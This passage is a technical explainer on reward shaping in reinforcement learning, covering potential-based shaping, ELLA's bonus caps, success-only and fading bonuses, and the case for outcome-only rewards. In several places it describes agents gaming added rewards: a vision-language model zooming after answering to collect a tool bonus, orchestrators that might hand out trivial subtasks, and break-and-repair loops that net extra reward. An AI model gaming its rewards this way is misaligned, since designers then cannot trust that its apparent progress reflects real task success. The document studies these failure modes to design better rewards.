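In their longer paper, Forbes and colleagues generalise the method so that it can take the bonus back at any time after the agent receives it, all at once or in parts, as long as it has taken back the whole bonus by the end of the episode. They prove that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policy is equivalent to one of these schedules for taking the bonus back. The flag potential is an example. In the 40-step detour, it takes back about 25% of the bonus in small amounts along the way and 75% at the end.

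The timing doesn't affect the best policy, but it can greatly affect the size of the last reward. If the agent picks up the key and fails to reach the goal for another 600 steps, neutralisation subtracts 0.2 ÷ 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 83, on the last step. The flag potential never subtracts more than 0.2 on any step.

#### Tests in DoorKey and at a cliff

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues warn that a large negative final reward can lead the agent to assign low values to states it reaches late in an episode, which during exploration are often the ones closest to the goal. They therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before taking the bonuses back in the same way. This makes the expected extra reward zero at every step, including the last.

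They trained agents with PPO on the 8×8 DoorKey grid, with a limit of 640 steps per episode. The agent received a bonus of α for its first visit to a position in an episode, α/2 for the second, α/3 for the third, and so on, so this was not a one-time bonus. Visits with and without the key were counted separately. The table gives the average episode length at the end of training and, in brackets, the number of training steps needed to reach it.

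| Setting | No bonus | Bonus kept | Repaid at end | Repaid, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | 35.9 (2.95 million) | 37.3 (1.46 million) | 37.1 (2.29 million) | 36.4 (1.67 million) |
| α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | 634.8 (never) | 60.5 (2.88 million) | 635.9 (never) | 51.8 (1.67 million) |
| α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | 634.8 (never) | 62.0 (6.07 million) | 634.7 (never) | 51.2 (1.26 million) |

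With the two larger bonuses, agents that kept the bonus took 17% and 21% more steps than those trained with normalised repayment. Both groups learned to reach the goal, so the extra steps are another case of the detour problem. Repayment without normalisation failed completely in these settings, doing no better than training without a bonus. The guarantee applied to both versions of repayment, so it could not be used to predict which one would work.

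With the smallest bonus, the agents that kept it learned fastest. The researchers suggest that in an easy task, an agent may find out that the bonus is worthless and stop following it before it has solved the task. Their significance tests compare episodes from the end of training, so they don't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

The second test was a small grid in which the agent has to walk along a cliff to reach a goal. The researchers deliberately chose an unhelpful novelty bonus. Agents that kept the bonus never learned to reach the goal, and neither did agents whose bonus was taken back without normalisation. Agents whose bonus was taken back with normalisation did as well as agents that never had one. On a longer 4×50 grid, the agents with normalisation did better than those without a bonus, but no group learned to reach the goal reliably.

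### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how long an agent takes to find it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) demonstrates this difference with what should be the ideal potential, setting Φ(s) to the true value of each state under the best policy. Every correct action then has a shaped reward of zero and every mistake has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

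In a test on a 25×25 grid, only the agent's starting estimates varied. An agent whose estimates all started at zero learned quickly but took a while to settle. Starting the estimates 0.01 lower avoided this delay. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 didn't learn the task within 100,000 training steps.

At 1, every action is a disappointment, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. At −1, even a mistake turns out better than expected, and the agent keeps repeating whatever it happened to try first. In general, an action looks good on the first attempt if

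shaped reward > (1 − γ) × starting estimate.

For the flag potential with γ = 0.99, a starting estimate of −1 puts the threshold at −0.01. Each step the agent takes while holding the key earns an extra reward of −0.002, which is above the threshold, so the agent learns to repeat useless steps. With a starting estimate of 0, the threshold is 0 and the same reward falls below it, so the agent tries something else.

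A neural network's starting estimates are hard to control, so Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential instead. This raises or lowers the reward for every ordinary step by the same amount without changing the best policy. The designer can choose the constant to offset those estimates and the task's own step reward.

The constant can't apply to final states, whose potential must be zero, and this can mislead the agent early in training. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.99, and the agent's value estimates start at zero. The constant that cancels the step penalty is −100. Ordinary steps then give a reward of 0, but the last step of any episode gives about 99, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. Until its estimates improve, the agent will rate any way of ending the episode far above continuing.

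Potential-based shaping has also had mixed results outside small test worlds. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared it with ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster, but its results depended less on the exact size of the extra rewards, which made them easier to tune.

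#### Leaving the last repayment out on purpose

In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) object to taking back the whole bonus at the end of the episode. They point out that if only the goal earns a reward, every failed episode then has the same return. An agent that got through the door and ran out of time one step from the goal gets the same return as one that never moved. Once the agent has learned this, it can no longer use the shaping to tell which failures were closer to success.

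They therefore let the agent keep the final potential. Their potential comes from a simplified version of the task, such as a map of only the rooms and their connections. The program first solves the simplified version, then uses each room's value as the potential for every position in that room.

Keeping the final potential can change the best policy, so Cipollone and colleagues train two learners at once. The first chooses all the actions and learns from the shaped reward. The second learns from the same steps but uses only the true reward, and the designer ends up using its policy. They prove that the second learner finds the best policy if its training method can learn from another learner's actions and the first learner keeps trying every action in every state.

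The same arrangement would work with an ordinary one-time bonus. In the detour example, the first learner would take the route past the key, while the second would learn that the direct route is better. But in a large environment, the first learner might take the direct route so rarely that the second has little data about it to learn from. A less drastic option is to take the bonus back only in successful episodes, so that failed episodes still differ in return depending on whether they earned it.

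#### Where the theory stands

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the theory as of August 2026 and finds it much stronger on whether shaping preserves the best policy than on whether it helps the agent learn. The main theorems identify extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. A few results show that particular kinds of shaping speed up learning, but there is no general theory of when shaping helps. The guarantees also describe the task, not the learning program, so they don't establish that a neural network will find the best policy.

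A designer might want to change the potential during training, for example by reducing the key's potential from 0.2 to 0.1 as the agent improves. This is safe even in the middle of an episode, as long as each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. The step on which the change happens then subtracts 0.2 − 0.099 = 0.101 from the reward, the final step subtracts 0.1, and the shaping total is still zero.

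But many programs store old steps and learn from them again later. If the program updates only the potential of the state entered, the shaping rewards of a stored episode no longer cancel. Recalculating the potentials of both the state left and the state entered with their current values restores the cancellation. According to Bahrpeyma, the agent then faces a new shaped task after every change in the potentials, and it is still unknown how this affects the stability of learning.

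The review also covers ADOPS (2025), a method from the same group as neutralisation. It uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the extra reward at each step, just enough to keep worse actions from looking better than the best ones, and it doesn't require the bonuses to add up to a fixed amount. In Montezuma's Revenge, it kept the benefit of a novelty bonus, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than training without a bonus. The adjustment is only as good as the agent's estimates, which are least reliable before the first success, when the agent needs the bonus most.

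## Limiting the bonus and making it conditional

The ELLA method (Mirchandani et al., 2021) takes bonuses back only when the agent succeeds, so failed episodes can still have different returns. Because the agent keeps its bonuses after a failure, ELLA also limits their size.

### ELLA step by step

ELLA's test worlds come from BabyAI, a set of gridworlds where the agent gets an instruction in simple English, such as "put the red ball next to the green key". The agent sees only part of its surroundings, and some objects are irrelevant to the instruction. It earns between 2 and 20 for success, which is 20 times the DoorKey reward, and nothing for failure.

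The designer also lists simpler instructions that might help, such as "go to the red ball". These are the possible subgoals. At each step, the program does the following:

1. A neural network predicts from the agent's current view which simple instructions the agent has just completed.
2. If this is the first time in the episode that the agent has completed one of them, the program records it.
3. Another network predicts whether that simple instruction is relevant to the main one. If it is, the agent receives a bonus λ. A single step earns at most one bonus.
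4. If the agent completes the main instruction, the program subtracts all the bonuses from the last reward, after undoing their discounts.

The last step is to apply the neutralisation described earlier, but only to successful episodes. With γ = 0.99, if the agent receives a bonus of 0.1 at step 10 and succeeds at step 50, the neutralisation subtracts 0.1 ÷ 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.149 at step 50. Bonuses therefore don't change how successful episodes compare, and a detour that still reaches the goal earns nothing extra. Failed episodes keep their bonuses, so their totals still differ and the bonus can guide even a method such as GRPO that uses only total reward.

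The relevance network learns during training. At first it treats every simple instruction as relevant. Each time the agent completes a main instruction, the program keeps only the simple instructions that the agent has completed in every success on that main instruction so far. An agent might pass a blue box by chance in one successful episode, but it is unlikely to do so in all of them. This works less well when main instructions rarely repeat. In the hardest task, which had over 1.5 million possible instructions, the relevance predictions were less accurate and ELLA helped only slightly.

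### How small the bonus has to be

A failed agent keeps its bonuses, so they must not add up to more than a success is worth. Let H be the time limit, r_H the reward for succeeding at the last moment, and |G| the number of possible subgoals. ELLA's cap is

λ < γᴴ r_H ÷ |G|.

A failed episode can earn at most |G| bonuses, worth less than |G|λ after discounting. The slowest possible success is worth γᴴ r_H. If the bonus is below the cap, every success therefore has a higher return than every failure.

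In the task PutNext-Room, the agent has 128 steps to put one object next to another, and there are 36 possible subgoals. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cap is 0.276 × 2 ÷ 36, or about 0.015, which is less than a thousandth of the maximum goal reward.

The cap shrinks quickly as the time limit grows. For the 8×8 DoorKey grid, with a limit of 640 steps, a reward of 0.1 for finishing at the last moment, and two subgoals, the cap would be about 0.00008. The typical key bonus of 0.2 is about 2,500 times as large.

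ELLA loosens the cap by assuming that a good agent doesn't need all the time allowed. If the best policy always finishes within 100 steps, 100 can replace H in the formula, and ELLA sets λ to 0.05. If it always finishes within 40, ELLA sets λ to 0.25. The paper tests these two values and the original one in PutNext-Room, along with 3, 5 and 10. The smallest bonus had little effect on learning speed, while the middle sizes helped. The largest ones distracted the agent and made learning unstable, which is unsurprising, since with a bonus of 10, visiting two objects and then failing earns about as much as the fastest possible success.

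The main experiments used bonuses of 0.25 or 0.5, well above the strict cap. Bonuses this large can make finishing late worse than not finishing. Suppose an agent in PutNext-Room earns bonuses of 0.25 at steps 10, 20 and 30 and could succeed at step 128. The reward for reaching the goal would be 2, but the repayment would be 2.23, so the agent would do better to stop short of the goal. In this example, the problem arises only when the agent would finish in the last two steps, which is a small drawback for a bonus that helps.

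With these settings, agents learned faster than with PPO alone in both PutNext tasks and in tasks where they had to unlock a door, or open one and pick something up. The bonus neither helped nor hurt in a task that consisted mostly of going to the right object. Each condition had only three runs.

The number of subgoals matters as much as the time limit. *EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) keeps ELLA's subtraction of the bonuses after success but replaces the designer's list of subgoals with questions made from the instruction. Each question hides one word, and a network trained on successful examples predicts that word from the agent's behavior. The first time the prediction is correct, the agent gets a bonus proportional to the network's confidence, and the program drops that question.

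Hiding each noun and adjective in "put the red ball next to the blue box" gives four questions. With four possible bonuses instead of 36, the strict cap in PutNext-Room would rise from 0.015 to 0.138. The agent still depends on a fallible detector, though, and might learn to raise the network's confidence without making progress.

### When the outcome is uncertain

ELLA's cap has the same weakness as CaPtain's ladder. The cap guarantees that every success earns more than every failure, but a policy that succeeds less often can still have a higher expected return than one that succeeds more often. This can happen in BabyAI because the agent can't know in advance where everything is, so the same policy may succeed in one episode and fail in the next.

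Suppose a success is worth 1 and there is no discounting. One policy succeeds 48% of the time and collects a bonus of 0.05 in each failure, so its expected return is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.506. Another succeeds 50% of the time and never collects the bonus, so its expected return is 0.5. The agent prefers the first policy even though it succeeds less often. With a single subgoal, the cap would allow any bonus below 1, so a bonus of 0.05 is well within it.

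A bonus near the cap can do much more harm. If the bonus is 0.9, a policy that earns it every time but reaches the goal in only 1% of episodes has a return of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.901. That is slightly higher than the 0.9 return of a policy that reaches the goal in 90% of episodes and never earns the bonus.

The possible loss is easy to calculate. Let F be the most that a failed episode can keep, p* the best possible success rate, and p₊ the success rate of the policy with the highest shaped return. Then

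p₊ + (1 − p₊)F ≥ p*, so p* − p₊ ≤ (1 − p₊)F.

With F = 0.05, the agent's success rate drops by less than 5 percentage points. If some policy always succeeds and F is below 1, the success rate doesn't drop at all. ELLA's guarantee therefore still holds in worlds where the agent can reliably solve the task, but on harder tasks the designer has to choose F based on how large a drop is acceptable.

### Paying only for a correct answer

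The opposite rule gives the agent its bonus only if it succeeds. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Before answering, the model can zoom in on parts of the image, up to a set number of times. A correct answer earns a reward, plus a one-time bonus if the model zoomed in at least once. Further zooms earn nothing more.

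If the goal reward is 1 and a bonus of c is given only on success, a policy that earns the bonus every time it succeeds has a return of p(1 + c), where p is its success rate. The agent can still prefer a worse policy. With c = 0.2, zooming and being right 76% of the time earns 0.912, while answering directly and being right 90% of the time earns 0.9. But the agent prefers a bonus-earning policy with success rate p₊ only if p₊(1 + c) is at least p*, the best success rate, so with c = 0.2 it can lose at most a sixth of p*.

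The table compares this rule with the others, assuming a total bonus of 0.2 and no discounting. Each entry is the lowest possible success rate of the policy with the highest shaped return.

| Best possible success rate | Bonus always kept | Kept only after failure | Kept only after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 30% | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

ELLA's rule limits the loss better than the success-only rule when the best policy succeeds more than 60% of the time, and the success-only rule is better below that. ELLA's rule also removes the reward for detours, while the success-only rule keeps it because an agent that takes a detour and then reaches the goal still earns the bonus.

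The success-only rule gives no guidance until the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and training compares groups of 16, 98.4% of the groups contain no success and therefore no bonus. The rule can change how an agent reaches a goal that it already reaches sometimes, but it can't help the agent find the goal in the first place. Zheng, Yang and colleagues removed questions that the original model always got wrong, so their experiment didn't test the rule on tasks where success is rare.

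The comparison covers the conditional bonus, an unconditional bonus and no bonus. All three tests use large images in which the relevant object is small, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Text reasoning only, no zoom | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Zoom, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
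| Zoom, bonus for any use | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Zoom, bonus only if correct | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming in. With the unconditional bonus, it zoomed in a little, but this did not increase as training went on. With the conditional bonus, it gradually zoomed in more often. The conditional bonus also gave the highest accuracy, 0.8 to 3 points above the unconditional bonus.

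The advantage over training without a bonus is much larger, but it probably overstates the bonus's contribution. The model trained without a bonus did worse than the original model on both HR-Bench tests. Something besides the loss of zooming seems to have gone wrong in that run, because a model that merely stopped zooming should have done about as well as the one trained to reason in text, which scored 22 points higher on HR-Bench 4K.

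#### Answering first and zooming afterwards

A later comparison was less favourable to the conditional bonus. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) started from the same model but added tools for rotating, flipping and drawing on images. Compared with a reward for correct answers alone, the conditional bonus improved four of eleven test results and worsened seven. Accuracy on rotated or flipped documents rose from 62.6% to 71.1%, but accuracy on one part of V* fell from 89.5% to 80.3%.

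The researchers noticed that the model often gave its answer before using a tool. If the answer was right, a pointless zoom afterwards still earned the bonus. If the program required the zoom to come first, a pointless zoom before the answer would still count. Success makes it more likely that the rewarded event was useful, but doesn't prove it.

Dong and colleagues therefore rewarded the quality of tool use, for example the overlap between the area the model zoomed in on and the correct area. Half of this reward depended on the best tool call in the attempt, and half on the call whose image the model named in its answer. Neither half grew with the number of calls. In the first stage of training, the model received only this reward and a small one for correct format. In the second, a reward for correct answers replaced the tool reward.

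| Reward | Average over 11 tests |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 64.3 |
| Correct answers, plus a bonus for tool use if correct | 63.4 |
| Correct answers and tool quality together | 62.3 |
| Tool quality first, then correct answers only | 67.8 |

The same tool reward hurt performance when the model received it throughout training but helped when the model received it only in the first of two stages. However, each stage lasted 200 training steps, so the two-stage model may have trained for twice as long as the others.

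### Fading the bonus out

A designer can also reduce the bonus gradually. If it falls linearly from b to zero over T training steps, its size at step t is b(1 − t/T). From step T on, the agent trains on the true return alone.

In the detour example, a bonus of 0.2 makes the longer route better. As the bonus fades, the direct route becomes better again once the bonus falls below 0.165, about 18% of the way through training. If the goal is 100 steps further away, the threshold is 0.060, and the direct route wins only after 70% of training. Fading the bonus corrects the objective, but the agent must still try the direct route often enough to discover that it has become better, and an agent already in the habit of taking the longer route has little reason to explore.

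Kimi K2.5, a model from the company Moonshot AI, learned to divide work among other models with the help of fading bonuses. It acts as an *orchestrator*, which splits a task into parts and gives them to *subagents* that work at the same time. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives its reward as

λ₁ × (reward for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (reward for the result).

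The first bonus counters an orchestrator's tendency to do everything itself. But it also rewards starting many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, so the second bonus rewards finished subtasks. An orchestrator could presumably earn both by handing out trivial subtasks. Over training, λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero, so that the final policy optimises the result. Kimi's announcement of the model describes this as encouraging parallel work early and then shifting towards task success.

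After the bonuses are removed, a limit on *critical steps* still favours useful parallel work. The count for each stage of the task is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the count is 31. If the orchestrator divides the same 52 subagent steps into 17, 17 and 18, the count is 19. Adding a useless fourth subagent leaves the count unchanged, or raises it if that subagent runs longer than the other three.

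Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, so the orchestrator did not go back to working alone as the bonuses shrank. It is unclear how much shrinking the bonuses contributed. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of such training, the public material is not enough to reproduce the full training procedure.

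Independent evidence also suggests that parallel work is a poor final target. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents different orchestrators kept running at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents in parallel, but it didn't save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

#### What disappears with the bonus

When a bonus is reduced, the behaviour it encouraged may fade too unless the rest of the reward supports it. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that listens to a user and can call tools before the user finishes speaking. In its first training run, the reward covered correctness and several other qualities but gave a bonus for acting early in only a small share of situations. Correctness rose, but in one kind of test the share of cases with a tool call before the user finished fell from 100% to 21%. A larger bonus in more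 situations restored much, but not all, of the behaviour.

If a subgoal matters only as a means to the goal, losing it in this way does no harm. For example, an agent that stops fetching a useless key has improved. But the designers wanted early tool use for its own sake, because it saves the user time. Such a preference belongs in the true reward, where it doesn't fade.

#### Fading by the clock or by success

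A fixed schedule can remove the bonus too soon when success is rare. If the bonus reaches zero after 10,000 episodes but the agent would have needed 12,000 to reach the goal for the first time, it loses its guidance 2,000 episodes too early. It then receives only zero rewards and may even forget what it has learned about the subgoals.

*LaGEA* (2025), a method for training robots to handle objects, ties the fading to performance instead. It bases an extra reward on feedback from a vision-language model, gives it only where the task reward indicates failure, and reduces it as the success rate and other signs of progress improve. An agent that never succeeds therefore doesn't lose its guidance just because time has passed.

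A bonus that fades only as the agent's success rate rises may never fade. If a bonus for a useless key keeps the agent away from the goal, the success rate stays low, so the bonus stays high. A fixed schedule would eventually remove the bonus anyway. A designer could combine the two by fading the bonus with success but also setting a deadline for removing it.

*Think Outside the Policy* (2025) combines fading with the success-only rule. One version of its method for training language models gives a bonus to correct answers that also resemble behaviour guided by expert examples. The bonus starts at 1, the same as the reward for a correct answer, and decreases linearly to zero. The agent ends up training on correctness alone, but the bonus doesn't help on problems it never solves.

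### The case for rewarding only the outcome

The simplest way to avoid a distorting bonus is to give no bonus. Much of Kimi K2.5's training outside the orchestrator takes this approach. For reasoning and agentic tasks whose results a program can check, the reward depends on the outcome, with an added incentive to use fewer tokens. Zheng, Yang and colleagues also started with a reward for the outcome, because they had no labels for whether an intermediate look at an image was useful. They added their zoom bonus only after the model tended not to use the tool in early attempts.

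*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, argues that an outcome reward is easier to specify and leaves the agent free to find solutions that the designer didn't foresee. Its example is "Move 37", a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward didn't prescribe how to play. The survey also argues that every added reward gives the agent another thing to exploit. The experiments above support this. The bonus for tool use led to zooming after the answer, and Kimi K2.5's reward for starting subagents needed a further reward to keep it in check.

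The same survey acknowledges that an outcome reward gives a weak signal and can reward an agent that was right for the wrong reasons. It also describes how to make step-by-step rewards harder to exploit by judging an action on the lowest reward that follows it instead of the sum. An agent then can't make up for a bad step by taking more good ones. This substantially reduced reward hacking in one study the survey covers.

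*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* responds to the case for outcome rewards by arguing that if only success counts, every step of a failed attempt has a return of zero, so useful steps look the same as mistakes. Its method, DARS, keeps the outcome reward for the whole attempt but adds credit for individual steps. A language model reads each finished attempt and marks which task requirements each step met, broke or repaired. A program then calculates a progress score between 0 and 1 and bases each step's reward on the change in that score. On ALFWorld, DARS raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over GiGPO with the same training budget.

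The score accounts for which requirements depend on others. In one of the paper's examples, a task has four requirements, two of which depend on the first. If all four hold and the agent breaks the first, it loses its credit, the two that depend on it lose part of theirs, and the unrelated one keeps its full credit. With a typical setting, the score falls from 1 to 0.38. Restoring the first requirement brings the score back to 1, so the agent should gain nothing overall from breaking and repairing it.

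However, the program usually limits the reward for a single step to between −0.3 and 0.3, which can give the loop a net gain. Breaking the requirement should lower the reward by 0.62 but lowers it by only 0.3. If the agent then removes the error in one step and meets the requirement again in the next, the score rises by 0.37 and then 0.25. The limit reduces the first reward to 0.3 and leaves the second at 0.25, so the agent ends up with 0.25 more than if it had changed nothing. The paper notes that this limit can stop the rewards from canceling out and doesn't claim that DARS preserves the best policy. The outcome reward still counts against a loop that leads to failure, but the example supports the survey's warning about added rewards.

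Whether an outcome reward is enough depends largely on how often the agent succeeds before training. If the agent attempts each task in a group of 16 tries, a 5% success rate gives at least one success in 56% of groups, so the agent can learn from the outcome alone. At a 0.1% success rate, few groups contain a success. A language model may start near the higher rate because of its earlier training, while an untrained agent on a large DoorKey grid is closer to the lower one. A designer who wants to avoid bonuses can sometimes raise the initial success rate by starting with easier tasks.
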